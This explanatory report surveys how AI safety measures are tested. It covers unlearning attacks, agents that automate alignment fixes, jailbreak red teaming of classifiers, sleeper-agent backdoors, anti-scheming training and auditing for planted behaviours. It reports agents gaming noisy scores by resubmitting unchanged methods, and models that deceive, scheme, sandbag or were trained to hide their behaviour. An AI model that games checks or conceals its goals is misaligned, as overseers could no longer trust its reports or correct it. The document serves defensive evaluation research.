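The Wikipedia result is the most revealing because that text teaches a model almost nothing about bioweapons. A model that can answer the questions again after training on it must have had the knowledge all along, suppressed by circuit breaking. Training on the dangerous subject is harder to interpret, because the model could be learning the material for the first time. The filtered models provide a baseline for how long a model takes to learn the subject from scratch. If a treated model can answer the questions much sooner, it probably still had the knowledge.

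Combining the methods worked better than either alone against several attacks, but no combination worked when the models were trained further and then given the passage. Teaching models false biology often raised their scores on the threat questions.

The attacks stopped at 10,000 steps, so they don't show how much more training a filtered model would withstand. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined group could use far more computing time. The models were also small by current standards, and the test covered factual knowledge but not laboratory work.

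The Wikipedia result matters to the imaginary company even if no attacker can alter its model, because an update meant to improve the assistant's tone is also further training on harmless text. The company should rerun the comparison after every such update, and give the control the same update so that the two versions still differ only in the intervention.

### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

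AI agents can now search for interventions themselves, and an agent that tries hundreds of fixes will find some that look good by chance. Chen and colleagues' experiment is useful for its results and its precautions against such false positives.

They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of retraining small open models to correct ten failures:

- sycophancy
- complying with jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
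- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a proxy for the goal (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results, and each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

The basic score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

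(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a score from 60% to 90% would close 75% of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the shares, so shares of 90%, 40% and 10% have a geometric mean of 33%, whereas their ordinary average is 47%. A method that made no improvement on any one of the benchmarks had a total of zero.

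The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. Each of the ten failures also had a second benchmark that the agents knew nothing about, and the agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten of these. Chen and colleagues then used these unseen benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so the results on them slightly overstate how well the chosen methods work. For this reason, they saved an audit by an AI agent for the end. In the audit, the chosen methods did better than the original model on almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger.

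The unseen tests revealed weaknesses that the benchmark scores missed. When agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it, but widened the gap by 12% on a second benchmark and closed only 2% on a third. For deception, a method that had barely improved its benchmark scores did worse in the audit than no training. The method with the top benchmark score did no better in the audit than an average one, so beyond the average method's score, higher benchmark scores brought no visible improvement in safety.

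The checks on usefulness were weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following fell with all ten chosen methods, and with five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. But Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on the company's blog, says the methods preserve capability. The paper's qualifier, "largely", is more accurate.

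In a separate week-long run on a bigger model, the agents' best result would have looked more than twice as good without a stricter check. The best method that passed scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 but was rejected because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Over-refusal was a factor in 69 of the run's 73 rejections.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic's summary.

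This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after submitting them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, measured on the same benchmarks they were trying to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the lack of revision and the bias from picking the best score, and don't call it a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same number of attempts, then test one final choice from each on new questions. The experiment does support the narrower claim that agents can cheaply produce candidate fixes for people to check. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 paid to the researchers.

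Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One of these 26 attempts ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, though Chen and colleagues excluded it from the results. Retesting the winner on fresh questions would remove most of the benefit of resubmitting, and of luck without cheating.

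Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a serious gap given the circuit-breaking result. They also chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment work lacks such clear measures, and that automating this work could produce systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer might then be confident in a fix that had failed. This could happen with hidden goals, since training against them may teach a model to conceal them.

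## Testing safeguards against deliberate misuse

The imaginary company wrote its 1,000 disguised requests before it switched the filter on, so it couldn't adapt any of them to what the filter blocked. A person who wants a dangerous answer will read the refusal, change something and try again, perhaps for weeks. Testers do the same in adaptive red teaming. They learn how a safeguard works, see what it stops and use that to plan the next attempt.

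In 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and broke most of them. A reported attack success rate near zero may therefore mean only that nobody has tried hard to break the defence. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing who attacked the defence and for how long.

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models to find out how much a reliable jailbreak would cost. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. But The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains that FAR.AI used about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks and deliberately left out adaptive attacks. FAR.AI regards the test as a minimum standard.

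Experts at the UK AI Security Institute could adapt their attacks. Penligent, a security company, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the experts found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it patched the specific jailbreaks they reported, so the two groups may have tested different versions of the model. Even so, passing a fixed set of attacks was poor evidence of how the model would do against these experts.

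### Describing the attacker in advance

The result of an adaptive test depends on both the safeguard and the attackers. The imaginary company should therefore write down which attackers the testers represent and what the testers may do. The choices in this example are invented.

| Condition | The company's choice | How it could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Experienced red teamers, standing in for biology graduates | Beginners might miss a weakness that one real attacker later finds and shares |
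| Time | Up to 100 hours each over eight weeks | A safeguard that lasts ten hours may fail in the fiftieth |
| Access | The public app, plus a description of the filter | Access to the model itself would let testers remove the filter |
| Attempts | Unlimited, with every attempt logged | More attempts give more chances to succeed |
| Bans | Testers lose an account after repeated suspicious requests | Without bans, testers can be careless |
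| Feedback | One retry after learning which answers counted | Real attackers often can't tell whether an answer is correct |
| Success | Half the detail of the unprotected assistant's answer, on all ten questions | A looser standard finds more breaches, many of them less useful |

Payment also affects how hard testers search. If they earn the full reward for obtaining half the detail, they have little reason to look for an attack that obtains all of it.

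### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters much like the imaginary company's. In the first design, one classifier reads the user's message, and another reads the assistant's answer as it is being written and can stop it partway. To train them, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and has a language model generate examples of each. The constitution permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

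*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme that invited 405 people to break a prototype, about 183 of whom actively took part. They had to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 per report. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

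To grade the red teamers' answers, the researchers first collected answers from a version of the model trained only to be helpful, with no safeguards. A language model turned these into a checklist of important details for each question and scored the red teamers' answers against it. An answer counted if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. The best participant succeeded on six questions by combining several reports.

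However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the long hours of red teaming tested a system that was too restrictive to release. The programme also uncovered faults outside the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software error, which let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grader, and the researchers think those answers were much less useful than their scores implied. The results also depended on the choice of questions, since only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest.

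To find out how much each layer contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts against several configurations. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to about 16%, and the model with ordinary safety training to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The unprotected model's rate was low probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters that the answers rarely counted as harmful. Nobody adapted the replayed prompts to the weaker configurations.

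Anthropic then built a less restrictive version, aimed at chemical weapons, and ran automated tests on it. The company's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but Sharma and colleagues say it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A company that serves chemists would need to measure refusals on its own customers' questions.

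The improved version had not yet been tested against people who could adapt to it. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a classifier-protected model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four $55,000.

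Anthropic points out that the trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could also work for longer than a week. The trial indicates roughly how much effort a first breach took under these rules, but not how often the classifiers would fail in normal use.

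### The 2026 version

In later tests, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that got past classifiers reading the message and the answer separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had one classifier read the answer together with the message that prompted it. This worked better but took 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce it. In the final design, a small classifier called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every answer, using almost no extra compute, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

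They counted a breach as serious if, on more than five of eight questions, a single attack obtained at least half as much detail as the unprotected model gave. The costs below cover only the classifiers and are relative to the previous generation, which is set at 100.

| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Breaches per million attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
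| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Message and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and no attack succeeded on all eight questions. The savings are large and convincing. The refusal rate is also low, at one query in 2,000, but the probe alone flagged harmless scientific questions more often than an external classifier did.

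The evidence for stronger protection is more limited because there were so few breaches. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaches on average. If breaches occur independently, a system no better than the old one would still have a 12% chance of allowing one or none. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. These counts can't establish that the final system is the strongest of the four, though it may well be.

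Who attacks a safeguard can matter more than how many hours they spend. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

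### Partial breaches

Programmes like Anthropic's look mainly for universal jailbreaks. When the first results appeared, the software developer Simon Willison objected that an attack working on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues made this choice because a novice making a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Universal jailbreaks are especially dangerous because the same trick may work on every step, which would make the attacker's chances much better.

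Willison's objection is stronger when a single answer can do serious harm, as it sometimes can in hacking. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that an alleged narrow jailbreak for hacking led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic has since restored access and published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale adds up four scores: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

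The draft shows why the comparison with existing tools matters. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been a severe breach because no other tool could find it then. The same answer today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The imaginary company could record partial breaches similarly by noting which questions an attack answered and what a web search would have supplied.

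The quality of the answers also matters, because some jailbreaks make them worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with each of two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An evaluator who recorded only whether the model complied would treat both jailbreaks as giving full access to its abilities.

### Expert time and cost

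The UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail score would not distinguish between them. Instead, it records how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. For requests about biological misuse, this took about 40 times as long on the newer of two leading systems released six months apart.

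That improvement was uneven. Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, said in the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute adds that some monitoring models check for only one kind of misuse, so a strong result for biology may be weak evidence about the rest of the system.

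More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team had broken the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, and that also worked when the model carried out tasks over many steps. Six hours is much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for harms other than biological misuse, which suggests that defences against hacking have improved. But these are single results from different systems, and experts work at different speeds.

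The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a useful measure because a developer can compare it with the time an attacker is likely to spend. Its main weakness is that it applies only to the first attacker. If someone takes seven hours to find a jailbreak and posts it online, the next person may need five minutes. Automation also complicates the measure. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a common AI processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Evaluators should therefore report human hours, computing time and money separately.

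FAR.AI's leaderboard measures safeguards by the estimated cost of breaking them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each to break. The difference helps buyers compare models, but even a novice attacker may be able to afford $14,000. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice attacker as someone with up to $30,000.

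### Repeated attempts

Many published results give the success rate for a single attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this for tests of requests about chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan, a security company, also sells testing and filtering products, so it benefits if customers worry about these rates. Its reports from November 2026 include:

| Model | Chemical misuse, success per attempt | Biological misuse, success per attempt |
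|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Across the 24 models in Gray Swan's public competition that month, rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

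1 − (1 − p)^k

For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical misuse, p is 0.014. With 50 attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| 6.2% | 47% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* cites a similar figure for prompt injection from the International AI Safety Report, about 50% success within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 6.7% chance of success on each would produce that figure.

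But attempts are not independent. Suppose that 2% of possible disguises work 70% of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is again 1.4%. Someone who picks one disguise at random and repeats it 50 times has only about a 2% chance of success. Someone who tries 50 different disguises has about a 51% chance. Once they find one that works, they can reuse it to get answers to 70% of later requests. Attackers also learn from their failures, which can raise their chances above what the formula gives.

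Results from Gray Swan's competitions suggest that some attackers succeed far more often than others. In one set of figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every message had the same independent chance, someone who sent 100 would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Yet only 1,179 people, or 26%, succeeded at least once. Some of the others probably sent very few messages, but skill is likely to explain part of the gap. Evaluators should therefore publish the share of attackers who succeed within a given time as well as the success rate per attempt.

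Bans change the calculation because a failed attempt can cost the attacker an account. Suppose each failure leads to a ban with probability b. The chance of succeeding before the first ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

With p at 1.4% and b at 10%, this is about 12%, even if the attacker keeps trying until banned. But an attacker who can open five accounts has about a 49% chance of success, almost the same as with 50 attempts and no bans. The value of a ban therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to get another account. The company should have testers try to pass its identity check, and should measure b instead of assuming it.

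Monitoring can also help after a jailbreak has succeeded, if the attacker still needs more answers. The imaginary company's abuse monitor raised an alert on the nineteenth day. An alert at that point might stop a project that needs three months of help, but it would be too late for one that needs two weeks.

### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

If a red team needs 90 days to obtain the help that a would-be attacker wants, the company still has to decide whether that is long enough to deter people. Clymer and colleagues offer a method for deciding this in their safety case for a hypothetical assistant. The method treats safeguards as a delay and estimates how many attackers would persist.

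1. **Write the requests.** Specialists compile a set of requests that represents the help an attacker would need on one route to harm.
2. **Measure the delay.** Paid red teamers try to get the requests answered. For each person, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.
3. **Add the cost of bans.** The main red team keeps its accounts, but the developer tells members when they would have lost one and adds time to their total. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check. This keeps frequent bans from interrupting the search for jailbreaks.
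4. **Estimate the risk without safeguards.** Specialists estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success causes, and how the chance of success grows with time. They do this for a world without the assistant and for one with an unprotected version.
5. **Apply the delay.** If an attacker could make 120 requests in 60 days with the unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 90 days, the attacker now needs 150 days to have the same chance of success.
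6. **Calculate the added risk.** The developer averages the chance of success over how long people persist, multiplies it by the number of attempts and the damage, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

In symbols, the fifth step is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number an attacker makes per day, and E(r) is the time needed to evade safeguards for all of them. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance of success after a given time, without safeguards and with them. The annual risk is then

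R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, and f(t) describes how long attackers persist.

In an example with invented numbers, three groups of attackers replace the integral. The safeguards make all work take two and a half times as long, as in the fifth step.

| Days invested | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
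|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 150 | 10% | 3% | 12% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.45% | 3.3% | 0.8% |

An attacker who spends 60 days using the protected assistant makes as much progress as one who spends 24 days using the unprotected version, so both have a 1% chance of success. At ten attempts a year, the unprotected assistant adds 0.285 expected successes and the protected one adds 0.035. The safeguards therefore remove about 88% of the added risk. If the company had set its limit at 0.05 added expected successes a year, the protected assistant would pass.

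It would fail if there were 20 attempts a year instead of 10, because the added risk would double to 0.07. Red teaming cannot determine how many people will try, so the company should rerun the calculation with its specialists' highest plausible estimates.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this part of the method:

- an attempt takes at least two weeks to succeed
- the number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time
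- attempts are independent
- the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes
- attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards
- they make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more

They admit that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious numbers. The assumption that attempts are independent needs the most care, because one published jailbreak could remove the delay for every attacker at once. In the example, the added risk would then rise towards 0.285. The fourth assumption could also fail if more people try because an assistant is easily available.

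The method also depends on test requests that represent what attackers would ask, and on red teamers who are at least as capable and motivated as the attackers they stand in for. If red teamers give up early, the safeguards look stronger than they are, and this error carries into the final figure.

Clymer and colleagues propose that red teaming continue after release to find new jailbreaks, with testers also searching the internet and black markets for methods other people have found. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, which left enough time to respond. The researchers call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also leave open what a developer should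 do about harms that take only a few days or a few requests to carry out, for which a month-long response would be too slow.

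## Testing training meant to remove deception and hidden goals

Red teamers can test whether outsiders can defeat a safeguard. It is harder to test whether training has stopped a model from deceiving people, because the model may also give deceptive answers during the test.

The imaginary company has this difficulty with its honesty training. The assistant gave false reports on 60 of the 200 simulated orders in the company's fixed test before the training, and on 2 afterwards. It may have stopped misreporting orders, or it may have learned which situations the company checks and still misreport orders elsewhere. Both explanations fit the new score, so the company has to find out why the score changed.

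### Backdoors that outlast safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to have backdoors and found that the deceptive behaviour persisted after safety training.

A backdoor can survive because training corrects only the behavior that comes up during training. Suppose someone trains a copy of the assistant to report orders honestly unless they go to one supplier. If later honesty training never includes orders to that supplier, the copy behaves honestly in every example, so there is nothing to correct. The copy would also get a perfect score on a test made from similar examples.

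The experiment shows that a model's bad behaviour can persist through safety training, and an evaluator needs only that result. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces a hidden goal, or whether such a goal would be as durable as a planted one.

### OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming training

OpenAI and Apollo Research studied misconduct that nobody had deliberately put into the models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers couldn't measure scheming directly, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. For example, an assistant takes a covert action if it knows an order failed and leaves this out of its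 summary.

Researchers used a method called deliberative alignment to train versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and treat doubtful cases as violations. If the model can't comply, it should refuse and alert someone. The researchers hoped that a model reasoning from principles would behave well in unfamiliar situations, whereas one merely punished for deception might learn to avoid getting caught.

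The test used 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, with different methods and for different purposes. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a 30-fold reduction for each model.

The improvement was much smaller on Chat Deception, an internal OpenAI test whose conversations resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. In a typical failure, the model claims to have improved a user's code when it hasn't. OpenAI warns that the two sets of results can't be compared directly because they come from different methods, and says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller. Chat Deception is probably the better guide for the imaginary company, since a false report about an order is much closer to a false claim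 about code than to an elaborate scheming scenario.

OpenAI also reports that rare but serious failures remained. The trained models recognised tests more often than before, which could account for some of the reduction. The researchers relied on reading the models' chains of thought to learn why the models acted as they did, which works only while the written reasoning reflects the real reasoning.

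The range of unfamiliar tests makes this good evidence that the training changed more than a few memorised responses. But both teams had access to the training and test data, so it isn't an assurance evaluation in Weidinger and colleagues' sense. OpenAI acknowledges that removing scheming and teaching a model to hide it better would look the same from outside. With most faults, developers can keep training until the bad outputs disappear, but with scheming they also need to work out why the outputs disappeared.

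### Giving copies of one model opposite beliefs

If a model is honest only because honesty earns a good score, it should become less honest once it believes that something else earns one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Højmark works at Apollo Research, and the team included OpenAI researchers. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes a grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training or in a test.

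The method has four steps:

1. The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They generate a second collection with the two preferences swapped.
3. They train one copy of the model on each collection, which gives the copies opposite beliefs.
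4. They set both copies the same task and compare what they do.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise that it is being tested. In one such attempt, a model reasoned that it should side with users over the grader because graders would reward that.

The documents give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences so that the model has to choose between them. In early experiments, when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that others shared it. A model that wanted to please its users might then follow the grader's preference because it thought the users had the same one.

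In the main honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then its task turns out to require that tool. Højmark and colleagues ran the test on an early and a late version of o3, both saved partway through training. Each percentage is the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
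|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty cut the rate to 9%, even though the same documents said that the company's leadership wanted the task finished. The other copy's behavior suggests that much of this honesty depended on what the model thought would score well. A developer who saw only the drop might miss this and conclude that the model had become honest.

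A second test, in which the model has to falsify a regulatory report or face bad consequences, showed the same pattern. The researchers tested versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so neither result applies to the o3 that the public used. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which is probably why both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than before. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either copy's change from its starting point.

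Højmark and colleagues also ran a larger set of tests on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For a feature f, the measure is

rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the preferences are swapped

A rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. The gaps in the promise test would be about 0.7 and 4.2 on that scale. Across four versions of o3 and 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership. The trend was weak or uncertain on some individual evaluations.

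To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other evaluations, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this error to that version's weak training, and found that more varied training data reduced it. Their explanation is plausible, but it leaves some doubt about how the method handles a mild preference. The method also picked out models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The average gap on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for a second model, Kimi K2.5, which had developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

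The imaginary company could use the method before and after its honesty training. Suppose that copies of the assistant with opposite beliefs misreport 45% and 10% of failed orders before the training, and 40% and 1% after it. The ordinary test would show a large improvement, but the gap between the copies would have grown from 35 to 39 percentage points. That would suggest the assistant mainly learned what the company rewards.

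A small gap would be less conclusive, because some models seldom recalled the documents while working on a task, and a copy that doesn't recall its new belief can't act on it. The company should check that both copies recall the documents before it treats a small gap as reassuring. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that something in the documents other than the stated preference favours one party.

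The post accompanying the paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) recommends auditing models for reward-seeking during training. By the end of training, an honest model and a reward-seeking one may both score well on alignment tests, and further training against bad conduct may only make the reward-seeking model better at predicting what graders want.

### Planting a flaw for auditors to find

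Opposite beliefs can reveal a motive that the tester already suspects. An alignment audit searches more widely, for unwanted goals or conduct that nobody has specified in advance. If auditors find nothing, the company needs to know how likely they were to find a flaw if there was one. It can estimate this by planting a known flaw in a model and checking whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

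Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025. They trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting its reward and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it. The result is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample, and no team can repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a related game with stricter rules. One team trains models, some of which sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability in a test. A second team, the auditors, has to identify which models sandbag. To win outright, the auditors must assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every other model, and a referee must find their evidence clear enough. Auditors who could only prompt the models and read their answers did not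 have enough access to identify the sandbaggers.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, which made the exercise repeatable. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that contained it or on documents that described it.

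Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. Before this step, models that had learned their behaviour from documents admitted it on about 51% of test prompts, and those that had learned it from conversations did so on about 9%. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%. A few hours of training can make direct questions nearly useless for detecting the behaviour, even though the behaviour remains.

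The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a second model judged whether any was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
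| Batches of text fragments for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of questions with the first words of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

For the three batch methods, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. The agent never used text continuation in two thirds of the investigations where it was available.

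One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked there, like those in its training material. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

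The agent sometimes misread good evidence. Petri's summaries clearly described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. The agent did worse with the adjustment meant to increase honesty than with no tool, because models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

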